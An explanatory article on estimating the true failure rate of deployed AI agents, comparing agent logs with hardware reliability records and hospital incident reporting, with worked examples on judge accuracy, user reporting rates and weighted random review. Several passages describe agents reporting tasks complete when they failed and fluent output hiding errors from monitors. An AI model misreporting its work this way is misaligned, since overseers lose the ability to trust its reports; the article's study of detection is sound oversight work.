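# Undetected and latent failures in the deployment records of AI agents

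## How failures are counted in hardware records and in agent logs

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a company's booking software, to carry out a task over many steps. Companies that deploy agents usually keep a record of what the agents do. The unit for counting is the session, which is one task or conversation that an agent handles from start to end. A session is a failure if it ends with a wrong or harmful outcome. The true failure rate is the share of all sessions that are failures, whether or not anyone notices them.

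A deployment record contains only the failures that a person or an automatic check detected. An undetected failure is one that has not been recorded by the time of the count. A latent failure is one that becomes visible only some time after the action that caused it. Anyone who uses an agent's record to justify giving it more independence is relying on an estimate of how often it fails. If that estimate omits undetected failures, a poorly watched agent will look more reliable than a closely watched one, and its owner may give it more independence for that reason.

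Engineers have counted the failures of machines for much longer, and their practice shows what a usable count requires.

### Failures and exposure in hardware

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, meaning the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. Exposure is measured in running time for a machine that runs continuously, and in demands, the number of times it is called on to work, for a machine that mostly waits. Even a complete list of breakdowns does not give a rate without one of these figures.

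Emergency diesel generators at US nuclear power stations have a failure rate per demand and a failure rate per hour of running. They stand idle until the plant loses its normal power supply, and then they have to start, take on the electrical load and keep running. Ma (2023), in *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, counted 282 failures to start in 105,430 demands on the main group of these generators between 1998 and 2022, or about 2.7 per thousand demands. Generators that had already run for an hour failed 263 times in 252,074 further run hours, or roughly once per thousand hours. The plants report demands and run hours every quarter or half-year, so both denominators come from records.

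Over 95% of those demands are typically tests, in which staff start the generators on purpose. Most of the failures are found this way because a standby machine can break while idle and give no sign. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes the same problem in the automatic shutdown systems of chemical plants. According to HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, the probability that an undetected dangerous failure has occurred rises with time until the fault comes to light and somebody repairs it. A proof test deliberately and periodically exercises the equipment to expose such dormant faults.

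The arithmetic behind proof tests is simple. Suppose dormant faults arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, and a test every T hours finds all of them. A fault then lies hidden for half the interval on average, and the chance that the device is out of order at a random moment is approximately

λT / 2

as long as λT is small. Halving the interval between tests halves the hidden risk. The formula depends on the test finding everything. If it finds only a share C of the faults, and the rest stay in place until an overhaul after L hours, the chance becomes approximately

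C × λT / 2 + (1 − C) × λL / 2

and the second term can dominate, because L may be many times T. HSE gives practical reasons why C falls short of 1. Firing an explosion-suppression canister to test it destroys it. Operators cannot exercise some components in the usual way while the process is running, and some test methods miss certain ways of failing altogether.

A high test count also leaves open whether a machine behaves the same way in a real emergency. Ma checked this by looking only at unplanned demands from 2003 to 2022 in which a generator had to power its part of the plant. The generators had no failures to start in 597 such demands, compared with 1.3 expected from the industry average, and four failures in 5,346 longer run hours, compared with 6.3 expected. These results are somewhat reassuring, but 597 starts without a failure would still occur about 7% of the time if real demands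 failed at twice the average rate, so the check could easily miss a moderate difference.

The diesel count also depends on judgement about what a failure is. Ma counts a slow start as a failure only if it takes more than 20 seconds, whereas most plants apply a limit of less than 10 seconds in a related reporting programme. Laboratory staff reviewed every event to decide whether it was a failure and, if so, which type, and Ma concedes that some uncertainty remains. More importantly, the count has a written rule and a reviewed list of events to apply it to. Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021) explain in *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* that counts of this kind feed the risk models that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses in its day-to-day decisions.

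### Hardware that fails without an alarm

Manufacturers often do not operate the equipment they sell, but they can count the units that customers return, repair or replace, and use the number of units in service as the exposure. This method works well when a broken unit stops working, but badly when it keeps running and produces wrong answers. Computer chips do this more often than their designers once assumed.

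Silent data corruption occurs when a program ends normally, with no error message, but its output differs from what a sound chip would have produced. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) use measurements from Google's data centres to estimate that about 1,000 chips per million cause silent corruption because of manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. The figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven computing platforms. These are lower bounds because the tests that identify such chips are not thorough. When all defects missed by factory tests are counted, including those that don't corrupt data silently, Google has about 5,000 chips per million replaced over their lifetime, compared with an industry expectation of 100 to 500 or fewer.

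Meta (2025) reports a similar order of magnitude for its own machines, about one fault per thousand devices. By Meta's account, the older and better-known kind of silent error, a bit flipped by cosmic radiation, had fallen to about one fault per million devices. Both companies are describing their own fleets, and outsiders lack the data to check their figures, but because two large operators agree, the rate is hard to dismiss as one firm's bad luck.

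A rate of one chip in a thousand is the share of chips that are defective, not the share of computations that are wrong, and a defective chip computes correctly most of the time. When Google ran test programs on processors it knew to be defective, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks of continuous checking.

How did Google find these machines at all? For one widely deployed type of server, Mitra and colleagues break the defective machines down by the method that caught them:

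| Method of detection | Share of defective machines found | Machines per million |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before the machine enters service | 12% | 479 |
| Further tests during service | 29% | 1,099 |
| Analysis of suspicious signals and events | 49% | 1,886 |
| Checks built into important software | 10% | 393 |

Each method in the table caught faulty machines that the methods above it had missed. The percentages are shares of the faulty machines Google found, so the table gives no estimate of how many others passed all four methods.

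Hardware does not reliably report its own faults, but testers can often reproduce them by running a program whose correct output is already known. A defective chip tends to go wrong again, though not on every run, and proving that a particular chip is at fault can still take experts several months. With agents, there is usually no known correct output to check against.

### What an agent log contains

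A typical agent log contains the messages between user and agent, the agent's tool calls, and the codes and data that the tools returned. It also contains the closing message, in which the agent often claims that the task is complete. An operator can easily count sessions from such a log, so exposure is easier to measure than the number of failures, although a session may be anything from a single question to a long piece of work.

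Agent logs generally don't record the state of the world after a session or what the user actually wanted, and both determine whether the session failed. The state of the world includes whether the booking exists, whether the edited file still opens, and whether the payment went to the right account. As an example of the second gap, suppose a user asks an agent to move a meeting to Thursday, meaning Thursday of next week, and the agent moves it to this Thursday. The calendar software returns a success code, and the agent reports that it has moved the meeting. Every line of the log would look the same if the user had meant this week.

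Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Failure Atlas*, distinguish between loud and silent failures in gateways, the software that passes requests from an application to several model providers. A loud failure produces a signal that ordinary monitoring picks up, such as a server error, a crash or a timeout. A silent failure returns HTTP 200, the web code for a successful request, and passes every standard health check while the task goes wrong.

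Pandey and Singh found one of their silent cases during their own stress tests. Two processes serving the same conversation each read its history, added a turn and wrote the history back, and the second overwrote the turn the first had added. The model then answered from an incomplete history, but every request returned a success code, and measures of speed, errors and server health did not change. They noticed the problem only because they were running a separate benchmark of how consistently the model kept to its assigned persona, and the scores dropped when traffic was heavy.

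They also claim that the most severe failures in this kind of software are the silent ones. That is plausible, because silent failures don't attract an engineer's attention. However, their catalogue has only five entries, two of them silent failures, and both authors work for a vendor. The catalogue shows that silent failures exist and how they arise, but it can't be used to estimate what share of failures is silent.

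### Why agent failures drop out of the count

Many failures go unnoticed because the output looks fine. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents a personal-assistant agent that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and had 4,286 automated software tests and 827 further checks. A logging bug put the text of an error page where the model's news input should have been. The model wrote an industry analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face, and the system delivered it to the user as a routine digest. All the tests passed, and the failure was harder to spot than a crash because the digest was well written.

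Wu collected 22 incidents over eight weeks and estimates that a person looking at the output eventually caught around 70% of the silent failures. The incidents come from one system with one human operator, who also classified them with the help of an AI model. Wu included only incidents that had a silent phase, so the 70% does not apply to failures in general. The collection also necessarily omits failures that were still hidden when the study ended, as Wu acknowledges.

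Other failures are detected late. In the same system, one component could not find a file it needed and fell back to an unfiltered mode for five days. It logged this, but nobody read the entry. A count made on the third day would have recorded the affected sessions as sound.

Agent logs also lack labels that mark failures. A test engineer knows that a generator should start, and can see whether it does. But if an agent summarises a contract and leaves out the clause on early termination, the summary may be good enough for a reader who wants to know the price and still be a failure for one who is thinking of leaving. The log contains the contract and the summary but no verdict, and competent reviewers may disagree about what the verdict should be. Automating the check does not remove the problem, because the check still needs a definition of the right answer. In the five-day incident, the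 software tests passed because their author had built them on the same wrong assumption about where the file was.

Finally, some mistakes go uncounted because they are corrected errors, meaning that the agent or a person put them right before the session ended. For example, an agent might delete the wrong folder, discover this two steps later, restore the folder from a backup and complete the task. The session ends well, so it does not count as a failure. If the user restored the folder by hand, outside the agent's tools, the log may not show the repair. Anyone deciding whether to let the agent work without backups would still want to know about the deletion. The diesel record is better in this respect because it keeps failures that staff could recover from and marks them as recoverable. Ma puts them at about one failure in fifteen.

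### Sensitivity, specificity and an invented record

A detector is anything that can mark a session as failed, such as a user who complains, a reviewer, a software test, an alarm, or a judge, which is a second language model that reads the log and gives a verdict. Two numbers describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real failures it marks, and specificity is the share of sound sessions it leaves unmarked.

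The number of failures in a record follows from these:

recorded failures = true failures × sensitivity + false alarms

The false alarms are the sound sessions multiplied by (1 − specificity). Dividing everything by the number of sessions gives the same relation for rates. With p for the true failure rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, the apparent rate, which is the share of sessions that the detector marks as failures, is

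apparent rate = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

The relation also holds for hardware. Google sends fewer than a tenth of the chips it detects as defective back to the vendors for detailed analysis, and Mitra and colleagues report that the vendors found no trouble in 36% of those. Some of these chips were probably sound, because Google may have to return a whole group of chips when the system containing them misbehaves. Others had faults that the vendor could not reproduce. A returned chip is therefore only a suspected failure, because the method used to detect defects has its own error rate.

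Suppose an agent handles 100,000 sessions in a quarter and fails in 4,000 of them, a true failure rate of 4%. The operator of a real agent would not know the number of failures. Suppose also that users report 200 of the failures and never complain about a session that went well. The reporting probability, the chance that a failure leads to a user report by the time of the count, is then 200 ÷ 4,000, or 5%. An operator who counted only complaints would calculate a failure rate of 0.2%, a twentieth of the true rate.

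The operator of this invented agent also runs a judge over every session. The judge marks 4,320 sessions as failures, and 2,400 of them really are:

| Invented record | Marked by the judge | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2,400 | 1,600 | 4,000 |
| Sound sessions | 1,920 | 94,080 | 96,000 |
| All sessions | 4,320 | 95,680 | 100,000 |

The judge's sensitivity is 2,400 ÷ 4,000, or 60%. Its specificity is 94,080 ÷ 96,000, or 98%. Even with 98% specificity, the judge raises 1,920 false alarms because there are 96,000 sound sessions, so nearly half of the sessions it marks did not fail.

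The judge's apparent rate of 4.32% is still close to the true 4%, but only by luck, because the 1,600 failures it missed and the 1,920 false ones it added almost cancel. The errors would stop cancelling if the agent improved. Suppose that in the next quarter of the invented record the failures fell by half, to 2,000, while the judge stayed as accurate as before. It would mark 1,200 of those failures and 1,960 of the 98,000 sound sessions, 3,160 in all. The true rate would have dropped by 50% and the apparent rate by only 27%.

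An operator can't work out the true failure rate from the 4,320 marks alone, because the count also depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which are unknown too. The same count could come from a perfect judge in a quarter with 4,320 failures, or from a judge with a specificity of 95.68% in a quarter with no failures.

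## The case for counting what users report

In the invented record, users reported only 5% of the failures, while the judge marked 60%. Operators and regulators still rely heavily on user reports, for good reasons.

### Why reports are worth having

Users see outcomes that the log does not contain. A traveller whose agent booked the wrong date finds out by the time they reach the airport, and a bookkeeper learns that an invoice went to the wrong address when the client asks where it is. Users also know what they wanted, so they can tell when an agent has moved a meeting to the wrong Thursday.

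Automatic checks are at a disadvantage because someone has to think of a failure before writing a check for it. Wu reviewed 15 incidents in the personal-assistant system and found that its written rules had prevented none of them, although they could block a repeat in 87% of cases.

A report can also explain a failure. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services interviewed administrators at 34 hospitals. Twenty-two of them said that under-reporting by staff made their measurements of harm inaccurate. They relied on the reports anyway, mainly because a report from somebody who was there can describe the circumstances and likely causes better than any other method of detection.

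User reports cover every session and take little effort to collect, which matters most for rare failures. Suppose one session in 10,000 ends in a disaster, such as a wiped customer database. The example quarter of 100,000 sessions would contain about ten disasters. A reviewer who read 1,000 random sessions would have a 90% chance of seeing none of them. If each disaster has a 30% chance of being reported by users, the operator has a 97% chance of hearing about at least one.

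Supporters of reporting also expect people to report serious harm more readily than trivial errors. Somebody who loses a week's work has more reason to complain than somebody who notices a misspelt subject line. Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011) wrote in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* that under-reporting in hospitals is less worrying if severe and preventable events are regularly reported. An operator deciding whether to give an agent more independence could likewise accept a count that misses mostly minor errors.

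### Who relies on reports, and who relies on silence

Engineers depend on reports when they argue from service history, meaning how long a product has been in use and how few faults customers have reported. A manufacturer might count returned units, for example. Incident databases pool reports from many organisations. England had a national one for its hospitals, and government regulators used it to assess how safe hospitals were (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015, *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety*).

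A failure reaches a shared database only if the organisation that received the report passes it on, and many do not. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, another study by the HHS Office of Inspector General, states its main result in its title (CMS is the agency that runs Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people). The reporting rates at the two steps multiply. If users report 5% of failures to an operator, and the operator forwards a tenth of those reports to a public database, the database receives one failure in 200, or 20 of the 4,000 in the invented record.

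Some sellers of customer-service agents go further and treat a customer's silence as success. Intercom's *Fin pricing* counts a resolution by Fin, the company's agent, when the customer either confirms that the answer was satisfactory or "exits the conversation without requesting further assistance". It calls the second case an "assumed resolution". Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* calls the two cases "hard" and "soft" resolution.

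The second category makes sense because most people who get what they came for leave without saying thank you, so counting only confirmed resolutions would miss many good sessions. But people also leave because they have given up or because they believe a wrong answer. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) estimates that users gave no overt sign of trouble in 79% of failed chats.

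If the operator of the invented agent counted every session without a complaint as a success, the success rate would be 99.8%. If failures doubled and users were just as likely to report each one, complaints would rise from 200 to 400, but the counted success rate would fall only to 99.6%.

Intercom bills the businesses that use Fin for resolutions, so the definition also affects what they pay. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on the company's forum, a user named bosbeest objected that Fin could be credited with a resolution even though a human colleague had written to the customer afterwards. The user asked why a colleague would write except to solve the customer's problem. Intercom replied that it had made a mistake at a public event when it promised that a colleague's reply would stop a conversation from counting as a resolution. It said a conversation counted if the customer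 had received an answer and asked for no further help.

Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, a marketing page, recommends scoring the quality of every conversation in addition to this count. It warns of a conflict of interest when a vendor's own AI grades work that the vendor bills for, but the score it recommends is another AI product from the same vendor.

### Scaling up from reports to failures

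To count silence as success is to assume that users report every failure. A better method starts from the share they do report. If there are F failures and users report each one with probability r, the operator should expect about F × r reports. Dividing by r gives the estimate:

true failures = confirmed reports ÷ reporting probability

"Confirmed" means that somebody has checked that the session really failed and has removed duplicates, since people also complain about correct answers they dislike. In the invented record, 200 ÷ 0.05 = 4,000, which is right. An operator who has to guess the reporting probability may get something very different:

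| Guessed reporting probability | Estimated failures in the invented record | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10,000 | 10% |
| 5% | 4,000 | 4% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 2% |

All three guesses would sound reasonable, and the choice among them matters much more than random variation in the number of reports. If the operator knew that each failure had exactly a 5% chance of being reported, 200 reports would imply between about 3,450 and 4,550 failures, with 95% confidence.

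The operator can measure the reporting probability with one intensive review of a random sample of sessions. Reviewers list the failures in each session, perhaps after checking the booking system or phoning the user. They then calculate the reporting probability as the fraction of these failures that users had already reported.

This takes more work than it seems to, because failures and reports are both rare. A review of 1,000 sessions from the invented record would find about 40 failures, two of which users had reported. That is a reporting rate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 17%, so the scaled count could be anything from about 1,200 to 33,000. There is also a 13% chance that users had reported none of the 40, in which case the formula divides by zero. *Exploring Safety Culture in the ICU of a Large Acute Teaching Hospital* describes a similar case. Reviewers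 found 16 adverse events in the charts of about a twelfth of one month's intensive-care admissions, and none of the 16 were among the 11 events in the hospital's reporting system.

To estimate the reporting probability to within about a fifth of its value, the reviewers of the invented agent would need about 1,900 failures and would have to read 47,500 sessions to find them. A review that large would make the reports nearly unnecessary, since even the small review of 1,000 sessions gives a direct estimate of the failure rate, 4%, with an interval of roughly 3% to 5.5%. Scaling the report count is useful only if the operator can apply the measured probability to later quarters without another review, which requires people to keep reporting as they did before.

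The review also has to catch failures that users miss. If reviewers overlook the same failures, the measured probability comes out too high and the scaled count too low.

### Hospital reports compared with patient records

Hospitals have tried this comparison many times, because they have both reporting systems and detailed patient records. *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents* (Sari, Sheldon and colleagues, 2006) examined a random sample of 1,006 admissions to a large English hospital in early 2004. Trained nurses screened the case notes for 18 warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating theatre. Doctors then reviewed the 448 admissions with at least one sign and decided whether a safety incident had occurred, meaning an unintended event in the patient's care that harmed or could have harmed the patient. The researchers also looked up what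 staff had reported about the same 1,006 admissions.

The two methods together found 324 incidents. The case notes contained 303 of them and the reporting system contained 54, or 17%. The reporting system's share of all incidents is probably lower, because the 324 don't include incidents that both methods missed.

Staff were several times more likely to report a harmless incident than a harmful one, contrary to what supporters of reporting expect. The reporting system contained six of the 136 incidents that harmed a patient and 48 of the 188 that did not. The type of incident partly explains this difference. Staff reported 29 of 52 falls, which they are used to reporting, but none of 85 unplanned readmissions, which not every hospital expects them to report. Infections often go into a separate system. The reporting system contained 39% of the incidents of types that staff were always supposed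 to report.

The American study found no significant difference between the reporting rates for lasting and temporary harm. Physicians had read the records of a national sample of Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008 and identified 302 events that harmed them. The HHS Office of Inspector General then asked the hospitals which of these events were in their reporting systems. Hospitals answered for 293, of which staff had reported 40 (14%). Staff had reported two of the 18 events that ended in permanent disability or death. Some hospitals may have failed to find old reports two years later, so the true share reported could be somewhat higher.

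According to the administrators, staff probably didn't think that most of the unreported events, which included deaths, needed reporting, often because nobody had made a visible mistake or because the harm was a known side effect. None of the 34 hospitals whose administrators gave interviews had a list of events that staff must report. An agent's users may make the same judgement. For example, a user who thinks that agents are always a bit unreliable with dates may correct a wrong date without reporting it.

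Users of an agent also differ from nurses in how much they have to fear from reporting a failure. Sari and colleagues list fear of blame and litigation among the reasons for not reporting. Someone complaining about a company's chatbot has little to fear, but an employee who forwarded an agent's faulty figures without checking them has more reason to worry. Sari and colleagues also list lack of time and lack of feedback, which apply to almost everyone.

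Patients are a closer parallel to users than staff are, and the Dutch study covered reports from both. Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues checked 498 adverse events from 5,375 patient records in 14 hospitals against staff reports, informal and formal complaints, and legal claims. Only 18 events (3.6%) appeared in any of these sources, though the figure is a little low because anonymous reports could not count as matches. Staff and patients each reported about half of the 18. The events staff reported were clearly more preventable, while those patients reported were more severe on average. The case for user reports predicts this difference in severity, but with nine or ten events on each side, it could easily be chance.

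Other comparisons produced even lower reporting rates. In *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors*, a team found 2,194 medication errors affecting a group of patients in a psychiatric hospital, where staff had reported nine. Macquarie University's *Medication error reporting not indicative of patient safety* describes a comparison at two Australian hospitals, where a tenth of drug administrations involved a potentially harmful error and staff had reported none of these errors.

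An operator with no measurement might be tempted to borrow one of these figures. The result would depend almost entirely on which study the operator happened to read:

| Where the reporting share comes from | Share reported | Failures implied by the 200 reports in the invented record |
|---|---|---|
| One English hospital, all incidents | 17% | 1,200 |
| US hospitals, harm to Medicare patients | 14% | 1,500 |
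| 14 Dutch hospitals, adverse events | 3.6% | 5,500 |
| One psychiatric hospital, medication errors | 0.4% | 49,000 |

Even a probability measured on the operator's own agent can produce a wrong estimate if it averages over failures that users report at very different rates. Suppose that 400 of the 4,000 failures in the invented record are serious and that users report 32% of those, but only 2% of the 3,600 minor ones. That makes 128 + 72 = 200 reports, and an overall probability of 5%. In the next quarter, serious failures double to 800 and minor ones fall to 3,200, so the total is still 4,000. Users now send 256 + 64 = 320 reports, and dividing by 5% gives an estimate of 6,400 failures. Dividing each group's reports by that group's own probability gives the correct counts of 800 and 3,200, so the operator can also see that serious failures have doubled.

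The same applies to types of user. An engineer who works with an agent daily and knows its developers will report more than a member of the public who uses it once. If the operator opens the agent to the public, reports per session will fall even though the agent has not improved. But each extra group needs enough reviewed failures of its own, which adds to the work of the review.

### When reporting changes and the agent does not

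Reporting behaviour also changes over time. A news story about an agent that deleted someone's files will prompt other users to check theirs. A report button beside every answer will bring in complaints from people who would never have searched for a contact form. Suppose that in the invented record such a button raises the reporting probability from 5% to 8% in the same quarter that an update cuts failures from 4,000 to 3,000. Reports would rise from 200 to 240, and someone watching only the count could conclude that the update had made the agent worse.

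Ten of the administrators in the American study said that more reports of some type of event could mean either more events or better reporting. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* found that punitive workplaces and heavy workloads discourage staff from reporting. A ward or a company may therefore send fewer reports in the same weeks that overworked people make more mistakes.

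HHS Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* found that a quarter of Medicare patients suffered harm in October 2018, slightly fewer than the 27% in October 2008. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that the share of harm events hospitals missed fell from 86% to 49% over the same period. A manager who counted only captured events would have seen a steep rise in harm when harm had not risen. Some of the improvement in capture comes from a wider definition, because the follow-up report, HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, also credited hospitals for events recorded in their other surveillance systems. An AI agent's operator who added a new source of complaints to an old count would cause a similar jump.

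Defenders of reporting can reply that many decisions do not require the true number. *Incident reporting and patient safety*, an editorial in the *BMJ* on the English study, argues that the value of a reporting system depends on what people want from it. One well-described report may be enough to find and fix a fault. Trends don't require the true number either. If the reporting probability is the same in two quarters, it cancels when the operator compares them:

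reports per session in quarter 2 ÷ reports per session in quarter 1 = failure rate in quarter 2 ÷ failure rate in quarter 1

If users report a constant share of failures, a drop from 200 reports to 100 over the same number of sessions means half as many failures, whether that share is 2% or 10%. But with about 200 reports a quarter, a difference of less than roughly a fifth could be chance.

The cancellation works only if the button, the publicity, the users and the rule for confirming a report all stay the same, and late reports have had equally long to arrive in both quarters. The mix of failures must also stay similar, but an update to the agent can easily change it. Developers fix the faults they hear about, so more and more of the remaining faults are ones that users don't notice. A newer model may also write more convincing prose around its mistakes. In both cases reports fall faster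 than failures, and the agent seems to improve more than it has.

An operator can remove most of the other problems by running the old and new versions at the same time and assigning users to them at random. Both versions then have the same report button, publicity and kinds of user, so a news story affects both counts alike. If the new version still gets markedly fewer confirmed reports per session, its failures may be rarer or only harder to spot. A review of sessions from both versions can settle which, provided the reviewers don't choose sessions based on complaints.

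## The case for expert review of randomly drawn sessions

An operator can avoid depending on complaints by drawing sessions at random and asking experts which of them failed. A computer picks from the full list of sessions, so each one has a known chance of review whether or not its user complained. The share of reviewed sessions that failed is then an estimate of the true failure rate.

A news story or a new report button changes the number of complaints but not which sessions a random draw picks, so complaint counts and estimates from random samples can move differently. Pinterest draws random samples of what its users see each day to estimate how much of it breaks the site's rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) reports that these estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports.

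### From 500 reviews to a failure rate

Suppose experts review 500 random sessions from the invented record and find 20 failures, which is what they would find on average. The estimated failure rate is 20 ÷ 500, or 4%. Another draw might contain 14 failures or 27, so the estimate needs an interval around it. A good choice is the Wilson interval. If p̂ is the share of failures in the sample, n is the number of reviews and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

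[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 20 failures in 500 reviews, the Wilson interval runs from about 2.6% to 6.1%. The simpler standard formula, p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 2.3% to 5.7%, but it is unreliable when failures are rare. If the reviewers found no failures, both of its limits would be zero, even though 500 reviews can't prove that the agent never fails. The Wilson interval would still have an upper limit of about 0.8%.

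The width of the interval depends on the number of reviews and hardly at all on traffic. With 500 reviews, an operator with 10 million sessions a quarter would get almost the same interval as one with 100,000 sessions. Halving the width takes about four times as many reviews.

A smaller review can still show what kinds of failure occur. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running coding agents, suggests reading roughly a hundred traces, or session logs, for this purpose. It warns that a review of this size can't give a stable rate for uncommon failures, and that estimating one requires a separate sampling design. If reviewers find failures in four of 100 sessions, for example, the 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate runs from 1.6% to 9.8%.

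The sessions must also come from real use. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a review in which people read all 100 test conversations with a Singapore coffee brand's ordering agent and confirmed 23 distinct defects. Reading them all meant there was no sampling error. However, a program had generated the conversations and included more difficult orders than ordinary customers would place, so the result isn't a failure rate for the agent's real traffic.

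### Verification bias

If reviewers read only the sessions that a judge has marked as failures, they miss the failures that the judge missed. An operator may still prefer this approach because 480 of the 500 random sessions in the example are sound, and reading them feels like wasted effort. In the invented record, the reviewers would read 4,320 marked sessions, more than eight times as many as in the random sample. They would find 2,400 failures, miss the other 1,600 and report a failure rate of 2.4%. The judge would also appear to have caught every known failure, although its true sensitivity is 60%.

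Medical researchers call this verification bias. Arifin and Yusof (2025) explain in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* that studies of diagnostic tests give biased accuracy figures when researchers verify the diagnosis only in selected patients. Doctors often have good reason to be selective, because verification may require a biopsy.

The remedy is to review some unmarked sessions too, and to weight each reviewed session by the inverse of its chance of selection. The estimate of the total is

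estimated failures = sum of (1 ÷ chance of selection) over all failures the reviewers find

Suppose the reviewers draw 250 of the 4,320 marked sessions and 250 of the 95,680 unmarked ones. Each reviewed session represents about 17 sessions if it was marked and about 383 if it was not. A typical draw would contain 139 failures among the marked sessions and four among the unmarked, so the estimate would be 139 × 17.28 + 4 × 382.72, or about 3,930 failures, a rate of 3.9%. Without this weighting, the reviewers might have reported the 143 failures in 500 sessions as a rate of 28.6%.

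*Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing* applied such weights to a cervical screening programme in India. The researchers had biopsy results for 670 of the 2,331 women. They grouped the women by their results on the three screening tests and weighted those with biopsies to represent the whole cohort. A related method, which *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* attributes to Begg and Greenes, takes the share of verified patients who have the disease and applies it to unverified patients with the same test results. With one judge and two groups of sessions, both methods give the same estimate.

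The medical versions have to assume that patients who skip verification resemble verified patients with the same test results, but a woman who refuses a biopsy may differ from one who accepts. Kim (2026) points out in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that people who choose model outputs for expert review set each output's chance of selection themselves, so they know the correct weights.

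Weighting the results to correct for how transcripts were sampled can change them a great deal. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built AI scanners to look for flaws in tests for AI agents. One scanner, based on GPT-5.4, looked for tasks with unclear instructions about the answer's format. Human reviewers confirmed 20 such cases among the transcripts they read, and the scanner had flagged 14 of them, an unweighted sensitivity of 70%. But the team had deliberately over-sampled flagged transcripts, and after weighting, the sensitivity was 25%, with an interval from 13% to 51%. The reviewers could also see the scanner's output while they graded, which may have influenced their verdicts. An operator can avoid this by hiding the AI judge's marks from reviewers.

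Checking unmarked sessions is worthwhile even when nearly all of them appear clean. For *TensorBound* (2026), a study of software bug reports, human reviewers read 600 records that an initial filter had excluded and found four that belonged in the study. That share is small, but its importance depends on how many records the filter excluded. In the invented record, only 1.7% of the unmarked sessions are failures, but they make up 40% of all its failures.

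A sample can't be weighted if nobody knows each case's chance of selection, as when a researcher picks interesting cases by hand. *RealCompanion* (2026), a test of how well models follow long real conversations, therefore keeps two samples separate. One is a proportional random sample of user messages, and the other contains 364 messages chosen because understanding them requires memory of earlier conversation. It uses only the random sample to estimate rates in the traffic, and the hand-picked sample provides enough cases to compare models.

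### How to divide 500 reviews

Drawing separately from marked and unmarked sessions is a form of stratified sampling. It can make the estimate more precise for the same number of reviews, depending on how the operator divides them. Precision is usually measured by the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate. For two groups it is

√[W₁² × p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂² × p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

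where W is a group's share of all sessions, p is the failure rate within the group and n is the number of its sessions that experts review. In the invented record, marked sessions are 4.32% of the total and 55.6% of them are failures. Unmarked sessions are 95.68% of the total and 1.7% of them are failures.

| Draw of 500 sessions from the invented record | Marked | Unmarked | Standard error (percentage points) | Simple random reviews needed for the same precision |
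|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random draw | about 22 | about 478 | 0.88 | 500 |
| Even split | 250 | 250 | 0.79 | 620 |
| Split in proportion to traffic | 22 | 478 | 0.72 | 730 |
| Best split | 74 | 426 | 0.64 | 920 |

The even split assigns too many reviews to marked sessions. About 97% of the remaining uncertainty (measured as variance, the square of the standard error) comes from the unmarked group. One extra failure among the 250 reviewed sessions in that group raises the estimate by 383 failures, or 0.38 percentage points, while one among the reviewed marked sessions raises it by less than 0.02 points.

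The best split gives each group a number of reviews proportional to W × √(p(1 − p)), where W is the group's share of all sessions and p is its failure rate. A marked session is nearly four times as likely to be reviewed as an unmarked one, because its outcome is much less certain. But there are 22 times as many unmarked sessions, so they still receive 85% of the reviews.

The operator needs rough failure rates for both groups to work this out, and can take them from a pilot review or the previous quarter. The split does not have to be exact. With 100 marked and 400 unmarked sessions, the standard error would be 0.65 points.

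Kim studies a similar design problem, in which a judge rates every item and experts rate some of them. In one example, the judge predicts the experts' ratings well in one group of 500 items and poorly in another group of 500. With 94 expert ratings, 33 in the well-predicted group and 61 in the other, the estimate is as precise as one from 200 expert ratings without a judge. A bad split between the groups needs 195 ratings for the same precision. The gain over reviewing both groups at the same rate is smaller, reaching 12.9% in Kim's most favourable case and barely exceeding 2% when the judge's accuracy differs only moderately between the groups.

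An operator can also use a risk score instead of a yes-or-no mark. Pinterest selects items with a probability based on how often users saw them and on a model's risk score, then weights the results to correct for the uneven selection. Dobi and colleagues found that this made rule-breaking items 6 to 11 times as common in the sample, depending on the policy.

The danger is that an item with a small chance of selection carries a large weight. When violations are very rare, a few such items can move the whole estimate. Pinterest's staff therefore watch the effective sample size, a rough figure for how many equally weighted items would be as informative:

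effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

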